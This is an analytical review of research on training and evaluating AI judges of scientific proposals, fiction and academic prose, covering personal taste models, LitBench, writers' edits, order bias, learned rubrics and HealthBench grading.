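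A low score on *TASTE* also does not mean that models have poor research taste in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models designed experiments to solve a fixed research problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with 2.3 times less compute for experiments (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the model could see the result of each experiment before designing the next, which nobody can do when comparing proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals came close to the published work on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

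### Why 92 pairs can't train a judge

The panel produced far too few labels to correct the models' taste by training on them. Cao and colleagues saw no average benefit from fine-tuning even with 256 labels from each of 17 datasets. The 92 pairs also contain less information than 92 separate judgements would, because they reuse the same 50 proposals.

Training on every pair would also leave none for testing. If a developer trained on 62 pairs and held out 30, the judge's score would be uncertain by about 18 points either way. Measuring accuracy to within 5 points takes nearly 400 held-out pairs.

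Relaxing the filters would give more pairs but worse labels. The number of labels needed for the same result grows roughly with 1 / (2q − 1)², where q is the chance that a label matches the consensus. q is about 0.87 for the filtered labels, which have 77% agreement, and about 0.62 for the unfiltered ones, which have 53%, so a developer would need about nine times as many unfiltered labels.

Collecting more of the good pairs would also be slow. The panel spent about 90 hours on scoring and discussion, or about an hour for each pair that survived the filters. At that rate, labelling as many pairs as Tong and colleagues got from citations would take about 350 working years. Baig and colleagues intend their benchmark as a test for judges trained on other data, which is a much better use for it than training.

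### Learning one researcher's taste from 15 comparisons

If many disagreements between researchers reflect real differences in what they value, a judge trained on everyone's labels will learn a compromise that may suit nobody. One alternative is to build a judge for each person, but one person can't supply many labels.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, deal with this by first learning what researchers have in common. Their method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and has four steps:

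1. A general model scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity.
2. A formula learns how much each criterion counts for researchers in general.
3. A "teacher" model improves the scoring rubric and adds rules to the formula.
4. The formula is adjusted to fit one researcher's 15 comparisons.

The method is named for the hindsight used in its third step, where the teacher can see what happened after each proposal, such as the finished paper, later research and citations. The teacher looks at cases the first model judged wrongly and works out what in the proposal should have been a warning. For example, if a proposal got a high novelty score merely for claiming to be new, the teacher can revise the rubric to require evidence for such claims. The method keeps a revision only if it reveals none of the later information and improves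 accuracy on held-out cases. After training, the judge sees only the proposal and the literature available at the time.

The formula for comparing proposals A and B is:

preference for A = sum of weight × (A's score − B's score) + sum of rule strength × (A's rule value − B's rule value)

A rule's value shows whether it applies to a proposal. If the total is positive, the judge picks A. Suppose A is 2 points ahead on novelty, which has a weight of 0.6, and B is 2 points ahead on generality, which has a weight of 0.4. The weighted part is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so A wins if no rule applies. But if the researcher distrusts novel ideas that depend on one untested assumption, a rule with a strength of −0.7 might apply to A alone. The total is then −0.3, and B wins. Such rules can express some interactions between criteria that a plain weighted sum can't.

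Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for the judge to learn from and 10 for testing. The score is the share of test pairs the judge got right in both orders, with more weight on choices the researcher was sure of. All the methods in the table had the same 15 comparisons except the one marked as having none.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons placed in GPT-5.5's prompt | 0.479 |
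| Comparisons summarised as a profile in the prompt | 0.481 |
| CIPHER, which keeps a revised description of the user's preferences | 0.524 |
| FSPO, which learns a numerical model of each user | 0.642 |
| Fan and colleagues' general formula (no personal comparisons) | 0.680 |
| The same with personal weights | 0.679 |
| The same with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The full method did best, but the general formula also beat every rival, using no information about individual researchers. The 15 comparisons added only 0.013, or about one of the 70 test pairs, and even the lead over FSPO is only three or four pairs. These results are therefore much better evidence that researchers share preferences than that the method learned what makes each of them different.

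The comparison is also somewhat unfair to prompting. Swapping the proposals in the formula only reverses the sign of the total, so the judge always picks the same proposal in either order, and even random weights would be expected to score about 0.5. A prompted model loses points whenever its answer changes after a swap. The results also depend on which model is used. When Claude Opus 5 replaced GPT-5.5, a written profile scored 0.634, close to the full method's 0.664.

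Personal comparisons did help more when the starting point was worse. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 with 15, though it didn't rise steadily and peaked at 13. Fan and colleagues also started from other judges. After the same personal adjustments, Scientific Judge scored 0.644, a general-purpose judge 0.583, and a judge that assesses research proposals with a rubric 0.667. Training on citations thus seems to teach a judge something about what researchers like, but no more than a good rubric does.

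Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so any judge that gives everyone the same verdict must be wrong about one of them on those pairs. Fan and colleagues also ran a live test in which 20 researchers from four fields explored proposals that the personal method and a prompted model had each ranked. When the two rankings disagreed and the researcher showed more interest in one proposal, the personal method had ranked that proposal higher 68% of the time. Both methods had the same record of the researcher's past activity, so the difference came from how they used it.

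### Learning from 2,000 ratings per researcher

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked far more of each person. They took 400 requests for research ideas that people had submitted to an online service and had five language models each propose one idea per request. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, which would take more than 30 hours even at a minute per idea. Three language models also rated the ideas, and the study treated each model as another researcher with its own tastes.

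For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a separate scalar judge from Qwen3.8-27B. One part of the loss trains the judge to put the five ideas for a request in the right order, and another trains it to predict the ratings. They trained on 320 requests and tested on the other 80. The table shows the percentage of idea pairs, excluding ties, that each judge put in the same order as the PhD researcher did.

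| Whose ratings trained the judge | Tested on PhD 1 | Tested on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| PhD 2 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.8 |

Each person's own judge was the best at predicting that person's choices. But the other person's judge was only 1.9 points worse for PhD 1 and 5.3 points worse for PhD 2, while the best judge trained on a model's ratings was 9.5 and 18 points worse. For these two people, having labels from any human researcher mattered more than having their own. (The judges trained on models' ratings also read a literature review with each idea, so their inputs were not quite the same.)

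A judge could have achieved part of its accuracy without understanding the ideas. Every request had one idea from each of the same five models, which ranged from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. If a researcher usually preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's ideas, a judge that recognised that model's style would do well even on new requests. Testing the judge on several ideas from a single model would reveal whether it relied on style in this way.

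Gu and colleagues then used each judge as a reward model to train Qwen3-8B to propose ideas. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the judge scored it, so that persuasive wording wouldn't earn a higher reward. A separate prompted judge took off points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or repeating it.

The PhD researchers compared the personal system's ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, without knowing which was which. PhD 1 preferred the personal system's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would produce a combined total of 36 or more out of 60 about 8% of the time. The result is still respectable for a model small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware, which matters to people who don't want to send unpublished ideas to a company.

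Gu and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time from the system trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings, and had Terra compare the results. Terra chose the full system over one without the trained personal judge in 51 of 76 pairs, and over one without the prompted quality judge in 69 of 76. The trained judge therefore helped the system suit its rater, but it worked much better alongside a prompted judge that penalised faults that are easy to put into words.

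## Judging fiction by the choices of readers and professional writers

Researchers may later learn whether an idea was good, and citations and expert panels are proxies for that. For a story, the only standard is what readers think of it, so the developer has to decide which readers to ask. The main tests of fiction judges use Reddit votes, edits by professional writers and scores from trained annotators. A judge that does well on one of these tests can still do no better than chance on another.

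### Votes on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people write short stories in response to a prompt, and readers vote for the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) turned these votes into 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. The test stories date from 2023 or later, and the training stories are older.

Raw votes are a poor measure of quality, partly because a story that appears early has more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals, and balanced the rest so that longer stories didn't win more often than shorter ones.

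These corrections mattered more than the amount of data. A small judge trained on 395,000 pairs that ignored posting times levelled off at 65% on the test. Correcting for posting time but not for length gave 1.03 million pairs and 70%, and the judge learned to prefer longer stories. Neither judge could see the posting times, so the first had presumably learned to like features of stories that people write quickly. (The test pairs had the same corrections, which favours judges trained on corrected data.)

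The best scalar judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, picked the more popular story 78% of the time. A prompted Llama model of the same size did so 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten prompted models, did so 73% of the time. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts, some of which asked the judge to predict Reddit votes, and used whichever worked best for each family of models. Careless prompting is therefore unlikely to explain the five-point gap between Claude and the trained judge.

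### Professional writers' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used far fewer labels, but from people with more expertise. Writers from graduate creative-writing programmes edited 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, and each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The edited version counts as better, so the writers didn't have to explain what they had improved. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a small judge that writes no reasoning on 1,000 of these examples.

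They tested it on their Writing Quality Benchmark, which combines 4,729 pairs from five datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy. They included Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, for comparison.

| Dataset | What it compares | Pairs | Trained judge | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine passages | 1,120 | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
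| LAMP-test | Machine drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Art or Artifice | Long stories by people and machines | 144 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Style Mimic | Two human passages | 300 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | Machine texts, with crowd votes | 1,959 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The trained judge's ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from the first two datasets. On the other three, o3 averages 70.8% and the trained judge 66.3%.

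Pangram got every pair in Synthetic Mirror right, so the human passage must always be the correct answer there, and a judge can get a perfect score just by recognising machine prose. The pairs in LAMP-test come from the same collection of edits as the training data. Training therefore taught the judge to mark down the habits of machine-written prose, which is useful. But the trained judge was no better than o3 on Style Mimic, which pairs passages by award-winning authors with students' imitations of them.

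GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, which means it preferred the machine's passage more than nine times out of ten. Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example in which a language model prefers a machine-written passage to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and praises the machine-written passage for its emotional depth. Putting five labelled examples in GPT-4o's prompt raised its average from 40.9% to 54.3%, and adding more examples didn't help further.

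Nine professional writers also tested the trained judge. They ranked three versions of a text: a machine-written first draft, a random machine edit of it, and whichever of 20 edits the judge had scored highest. The judge's choice had the best average rank, at 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The judge's preferences matched the writers' 66% of the time. But Chakrabarty and colleagues had discarded edits that the judge scored below the first draft, so the rankings can't show whether it wrongly rejected any good ones.

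### Trained annotators' scores

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove the easy cases by filtering out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of machine-written texts, in genres from fiction and poetry to advertising. After eight hours of training, eleven annotators scored texts from 0 to 3 for qualities such as originality and style. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

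Four scalar judges averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, both barely better than guessing. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% accuracy for trained generative judges, but that is the best judge's score in English. The three generative judges scored about 65% when averaged in the same way as the scalar ones. The prompted model Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% in English, higher than two of the three trained generative judges.

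These results differ greatly from those on LitBench, mainly because the trained judges had different training. Fein and colleagues trained their judges on tens of thousands of pairs like the ones in the test. Ying and colleagues used existing judges, one of them designed for mathematics, without training any of them on creative writing. Their benchmark therefore tests whether judges trained on other preferences can recognise good creative writing, and most couldn't.

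The data also have problems. The benchmark was meant to exclude large differences in length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a bias towards long texts would have improved a judge's score. Two scalar judges have identical English scores in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. Ying and colleagues emphasise how widely scores vary between genres, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only 23 pairs of English scripts.

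### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer prompted judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. GPT-5.2 scored 53% without a rubric and 57% with one. No other model gained from the rubric. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, had the best score, at 64%.

Many of these verdicts depended on the order of the texts. When the order was swapped, GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 46% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62%, and Kimi-K2.6 on only 11%. The first two figures are much higher than the order effects Lukassen and colleagues measured in other models from 2026, perhaps because these texts are long and have no obvious faults.

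Order bias hides some of DeepSeek's skill. Chen and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, so a judge gets half a point for a pair if its verdict changes when the order is swapped. This implies that DeepSeek was right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. For GPT-5.2 the figure is only about 55%, so removing its order bias wouldn't have made it a good judge.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest result of 2026 in favour of training. It tested how often judges picked the best of four stories, a task on which guessing scores 25%. Its trained judge, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, scored 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the same base model without training and 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the large prompted models. A Llama model trained on the same data scored only 61.4%, so the result depended heavily on the starting model.

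But it isn't clear how much of this is human taste. Four language models voted on most of the test labels before people checked them, and a checker who starts from a model's ranking may tend to accept it. A language model also labelled more than half of the 100,000 training pairs, while only about 6,000 pairs were based on which stories readers had chosen to read. In a separate test, people ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and the trained judge usually chose a story that people ranked higher than those the other trained judges chose.

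*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) found the opposite on retold stories. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash, a prompted general model, had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings. The average correlations for two smaller specialised judges were 0.25 and 0.30. Like the judges that Ying and colleagues tested, these were trained for evaluation in general rather than for judging stories.

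A judge trained on stories still seems to have an advantage when judging more stories of the same kind, while a general-purpose trained judge often has none. But none of these tests includes the strongest general models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published those models' scores on LitBench.

### Whether written reasoning helps

Fein and colleagues found that a generative judge that names the better story straight away was as accurate as the scalar judge, at 78%. When they trained it to write its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. Ying and colleagues, however, concluded that judging creative writing probably requires explicit reasoning, because their generative judges beat the scalar ones.

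The second conclusion is hard to defend. The generative and scalar judges differed in their base models and training data as well as in whether they reasoned. Reasoning also made no consistent difference among the prompted judges. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, 20 points below Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason before answering.

The LitBench comparison is better controlled, but it tests only one way of learning to reason. The judge learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which picked the more popular story only 70% of the time. As with SFR-Judge's critiques, these explanations may have had little to do with readers' reasons for preferring a story.

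In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested imitation separately from other ways of learning to write critiques. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B using 12,000 human-written critiques of chatbot answers. Training the models only to imitate these critiques lowered accuracy on LitBench from 62.8% to 60.5% for Qwen and from 67.0% to 63.8% for Gemma.

Their own method uses the critiques differently. A second model learns from them to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. If the judge reaches the right verdict, it earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus that depends on how well its critique covers those points:

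coverage = 2 × points right / (2 × points right + points missed + 2 × points wrong)

If a critique gets two of three points right and misses the third, its coverage is 4/5 = 0.80. If it gets the third point wrong instead, its coverage is 4/6 = 0.67.

The list also helps when every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict. In that case, the reinforcement learning used for JudgeLRM gives the judge nothing to learn from. With the list, the judge receives the points that one of its critiques missed or got wrong, but not the answer, and makes another attempt. If that attempt reaches the right verdict, the judge learns from it.

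Rewarding more than the verdict raised accuracy on LitBench from 63.3% to 65.7% for Qwen and from 66.7% to 69.6% for Gemma. But Gemma reached 69.3% with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method, so the added complexity barely helped on stories. It helped more on the crowd votes from the Writing Quality Benchmark, where Gemma scored 65.2% instead of 61.8%.

All these scores are well below the 78% scored by the scalar judge that Fein and colleagues trained. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues mixed the story pairs with others about code, mathematics and safety, so their judges had fewer votes on stories to learn from.

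Chakrabarty and colleagues did find a benefit from explanations. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 57.6% when trained on pairs alone and 67.3% when trained to give reasons with its verdict. It averaged 70.2% when the explanations were in its training inputs instead of its outputs. Most of the improvement came from the 144 pairs in Art or Artifice. The small judge that generates no text still had the highest average.

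Training a judge to repeat somebody else's reasons therefore often makes it worse, although reasoning itself isn't always harmful. For quality that is hard to describe, the judges with the best results so far learn verdicts directly from many labels of the right kind.

### Whose taste a judge learns

Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, while many losing stories seemed dry or confusing. A judge trained on these votes will probably favour a good joke over a quiet story that a literary editor would choose. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and they vote partly for social reasons unrelated to the story. Correcting for posting time does not remove these influences from the labels.

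The table shows what happened when researchers tested judges on the preferences of other people.

| Labels the judge learned from | Labels it was tested on | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | New Reddit votes | 78% | 50% |
| Reddit votes | Crowd workers' choices | 57% | 50% |
| Writers' edits | Held-out examples from the same collection | 72.6% | 50% |
| Writers' edits | Crowd votes in LM Arena | 51.0% | 50% |
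| Writers' edits | Best of four in *StoryAlign* | 24.0% | 25% |

For the second row, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used their judge to pick the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred the story the judge rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so this is a weak result, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Disagreement among the workers may also have lowered both scores.

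The judge trained on writers' edits did no better than guessing on either outside test. Different taste may explain this, but the texts also differed. The judge was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, and many of the test texts were much longer. Most comparisons were also between two machine-written texts, where its ability to recognise machine prose would have helped little. The tests therefore don't show how much of the failure came from a real disagreement between professionals and other readers.

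Professional writers also disagree with one another. The judge agreed more often with the majority of three writers than with individual writers, which could only happen if the writers sometimes disagreed. When the judge scored two versions within half a point of each other, a single writer preferred the higher-scoring one about 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. Fein and colleagues cite older psychological research in which expert writers agreed closely when ranking poems and prose, so how much writers disagree presumably depends on how similar the texts are.

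A developer can also build a preference into the labels without asking any readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues later retrained their judge with 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and 80 that creative-writing students had published in literary magazines. They gave each paragraph in the first group a 10 and each in the second a 7.5, based on the writers' reputations rather than a comparison of the paragraphs. The new judge gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when they all wrote without detailed content to work from. The models may well be worse writers, but this judge can't test that independently because it was trained to give award-winning authors a 10.

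### The preferences that prompted judges start with

A prompted judge already prefers some kinds of writing before it is given any labels. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model scored stories by people and by other models on 11 dimensions of creativity. Its scores differed significantly from human scores on all 11, and it strongly favoured the machine-written stories even though it wasn't told who had written them. General models have a similar preference in academic prose.

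*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) suggests that how a model writes is a poor guide to which writing it will prefer, so the obvious explanation, that models prefer writing like their own, is too simple. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made the model's own very short stories more predictable, but barely increased its preference for predictable stories by others.

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had language models trained to have different characters score the same stories, and found that a judge's character also affected its scores. The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, so favouritism doesn't explain most of the shift. AI companies now train their models' characters deliberately, usually for reasons unrelated to judging fiction. Replacing a prompted judge with a newer model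 may therefore change the judging standard, even if the prompt and rubric stay the same.

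## Rewriting the criteria until they favour expert prose

Prompted judges favour machine-written text in academic papers as well as in stories. One way to correct this is to train a judge on expert choices. Another is to keep the judge's weights fixed and automatically revise its rubric until its scores match expert choices. This produces a learned rubric. Meta described such a method in a September 2026 blog post about "unslopping" AI ("slop" means poor machine-written text), and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

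### Replacing a section of a published paper

Li and colleagues took published computer science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement. The replacement had to be about as long as the original. Without a limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long, which tended to raise their scores.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each served as both writer and judge. The judge read the rest of the paper and compared the human and machine versions of the section twice, once in each order. A version won only if the judge picked it both times. The machine's version won 63.5% to 84.6% of pairs, depending on the writer and the judge, and some of the remaining pairs were ties. Those percentages correspond to 33 and 44 pairs out of 52, so the test was probably small.

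Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each paper. With these rubrics, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

We can't tell from this test whether the judges were wrong, because no people compared the originals with the replacements. Li and colleagues assumed that the originals were better because they came from well-written papers, but they had relied partly on a model's opinion of good writing to choose those papers. Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, rated 400 papers, and they took the top 13.

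A blind test by one essayist, who drafts with Claude's help, supports the assumption for at least one reader. He preferred human-written text to a model's rewrites in 90% of cases, while his model judge preferred it in 5%. Reversing the judge's verdicts would bring them much closer to his, but mainly because the judge would then almost always pick the human text. That wouldn't help him choose between machine drafts, which is what he wanted a judge for.

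### Why the first rubrics favoured the machine

The starting instructions were to write rubrics that name the particular claims, methods and results a strong section of the paper must convey, and to avoid criteria that could apply to any paper. Li and colleagues found that this produced long checklists of content. A replacement introduction that summarised the whole paper met most of the items, while the original lost marks for details the author had deliberately left for later sections.

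Checklists of content may also be easier for judges to apply. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models grade research reports against criteria written by experts. The models disagreed on 14% to 15% of the criteria about enumeration and depth, but on 27.9% of those about critical analysis.

Looking for particular faults seems to work better than asking for an overall verdict. The essayist replaced his judge with a panel of critics that each looked for one kind of faulty thinking, plus a program that counted typical machine phrasing. He used both to guide a model's revisions of its own text. In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, he chose the revised version over the human one about half the time, though he had designed the checks to suit himself and recognised some of the human paragraphs.

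### The revision loop

Li and colleagues revised the instructions for writing rubrics, rather than a single rubric, so that the result could be used on any paper. They used eight of the 13 papers for revision and held out five. Each paper gave four examples, one for each missing section. A round of revision works as follows:

1. A model reads a paper with one section missing and follows the current instructions to write a rubric of four to six weighted criteria. It doesn't see the author's version of the section.
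2. A judge scores the author's section and a machine-written one from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program takes the weighted average and lowers it if the section is much too long or too short.
3. The program subtracts the machine's score from the author's to get the gap.
4. Another model, the optimiser, reads the current instructions, the average scores and a list of the training examples, starting with the worst gaps. The list includes the judge's one-line reasons, but not the sections themselves.
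5. The optimiser rewrites the instructions to widen the gap. It has a limit of about 1,600 words, so it has to merge criteria instead of adding more each time.

They ran seven rounds and kept the best version. On the held-out papers, the gap rose from −4.2, passed zero in the fourth round, and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. The peak is probably slightly inflated because it is the best of several results on only 20 sections, but this effect is much too small to explain the overall change.

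The average score for the expert sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the machine sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. (Those figures give a final gap of 2.3, so they may come from a later round than the peak.) About three quarters of the change came from marking the machine sections down. The expert sections still got only half marks, which suggests that the new rubrics capture the faults of machine prose better than the strengths of expert prose.

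The revised instructions give the most weight, 35% to 40% of the score, to whether a section keeps to its purpose. A single minor detail that belongs elsewhere limits the score on that criterion to 5 out of 10, while leaving such details out does not lower the score. The other criteria cover selecting the right material, being concise, and describing precisely what the section needs to include.

Some of the new rules are too strict. One treats any mention of the authors' own method in a related-work section as a critical failure. Li and colleagues name their method several times in their own related-work section, as many good papers do. The rule may separate the authors' writing from the models' in 13 papers, but it isn't a general standard of good writing.

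The method also needs capable models. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 worked as optimisers, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to find instructions that favoured the human authors. When Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, applied learned rubrics to stories and Wikipedia articles, it still scored the machine's text slightly higher, while stronger judges using the same rubrics preferred the human text.

### Training a writer on the learned rubrics

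Li and colleagues then used the rubrics as a reward to train Qwen3.5-27B to write, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. For papers, they trained the writer on a first set of rubrics, learned a second set against the improved writer, and trained it again. They kept a third set for testing. For stories and Wikipedia articles, they learned one set and used it for both training and testing.

The table shows some of the results, with GPT-5.6 as the judge. Scores are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

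| Writer | Papers, first rubrics | Papers, second rubrics | Papers, third rubrics | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues rank the paper writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained model first at 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.4. But Opus 5.5's lowest score comes from the first rubrics, which the trained model had practised on. On the third rubrics, which neither had trained on, the two are level. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may be biased towards their model. The trained model's improvement over its untrained version, from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third rubrics, is more convincing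 than its lead over Opus 5.5.

The second rubrics gave every model in the table a higher score than the human authors. This is odd for rubrics designed to favour human writing, but the loop had only compared the authors with the partly trained Qwen model. The general models presumably didn't share that model's faults. A learned rubric can therefore turn out to be mostly a description of what one model does badly. (GPT-5.6 was also judging its own work here, which may have helped it.)

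The story task was to continue novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners for about 300 words. Training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, but it was scored on the same rubrics used in training, so the comparison with the general models isn't fair. On Wikipedia articles, the trained model remained far behind the general models. Li and colleagues blame the training judge, which may have been too weak. The writing models also had little to work from beyond a title and a section heading, so a small model's lack of knowledge could be part of the reason.

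People made only 38 blind judgements. The researchers who developed the method preferred the trained model to the untrained one for 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and for 19 of 20 story continuations. These results are far too one-sided to be chance, but the researchers knew which faults the training was meant to remove, and none of the comparisons included a human original or a stronger model. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) quotes Jason Weston, one of the researchers, as claiming that they had "solved the AI slop problem". The results are good evidence only that the training greatly improved a fairly small model.

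### Why rubrics work better in medicine

Rubrics that experts write in advance have worked well in medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) consists of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. A model grades the answers against these criteria.

The usual measure of the grader's agreement with physicians is macro F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Averaging the two stops a grader from scoring well just by giving the more common verdict. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the original grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the conversation's theme.

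Later tests gave similar results. *MeditronFO* (2026) used 29,511 judgements and found that Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, tested model graders on 52 of the English cases and found them slightly behind physicians, at about 0.67 compared with 0.728. So a model can check these criteria about as well as a physician can, but physicians often disagree with each other. In the Japanese version, two physicians gave the same verdict on only 75.6% of criteria. Agreement also varies with the model whose answers are being graded. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, macro F1 between two groups of physicians ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models.

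Two graders that match physicians about equally well can still give quite different scores. *MeditronFO* compared the scores Gemma gave one model with those OpenAI had published for the same model, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard questions, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on.

All these figures measure whether the grader applies each criterion correctly, not whether the criteria are right. Gunjal and colleagues provide better evidence on the criteria themselves. They trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, using different rewards, and tested it on 1,000 others.

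| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A judge's overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics worked much better than no rubric, but rubrics written by a model that was shown a good answer worked just as well. HealthBench scores answers with physicians' rubrics, which gives models trained on rubrics an advantage. But in a separate experiment, training on rubrics also led to higher accuracy on multiple-choice science questions than training on marks given without a rubric, by up to 7% in relative terms.

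Medical answers are easier to judge with a rubric than prose is. One example question from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric requires the right formula, a recommended dose of about 150 mEq and an explanation of why correcting the whole deficit at once is dangerous. Omitting any of these makes the answer worse, whereas omitting a correct and relevant detail from an abstract often improves it.

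This probably also explains why the two projects reached opposite conclusions about specific criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric for each question worked better than a single general list for all of them. In Meta's experiment, the specific rubrics failed, and the revised rubrics were much the same for every paper.

Training can help even when the criteria are factual. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash check students' chemistry answers against a rubric. Its accuracy was 78.0%, or 80.7% with five graded examples in the prompt. A small model that earlier researchers had trained on graded answers reached 86.8%. Experts can therefore write the criteria while a trained judge decides whether an answer meets them.

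### What a learned rubric adds and what it leaves out

Meta's experiment doesn't show that a learned rubric beats an expert's, because no expert wrote the first rubrics. Much of what the optimiser found, such as not summarising the whole paper in the introduction, is standard advice that a good editor could have given at the start.

An editor would find it harder to predict how a particular model will fail, or how a particular judge will misread a criterion. A judge might use a harmless-looking criterion such as "Covers the main contribution" to penalise an author for leaving out the training details. The loop finds such problems because the optimiser reads the judge's reasons whenever the machine's section wins. This automates and speeds up what practitioners in the study by Shankar and colleagues did when they changed their criteria after seeing bad outputs. The loop can also add rules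 that a plain weighted sum can't express, such as a limit on the score when a certain fault is present.

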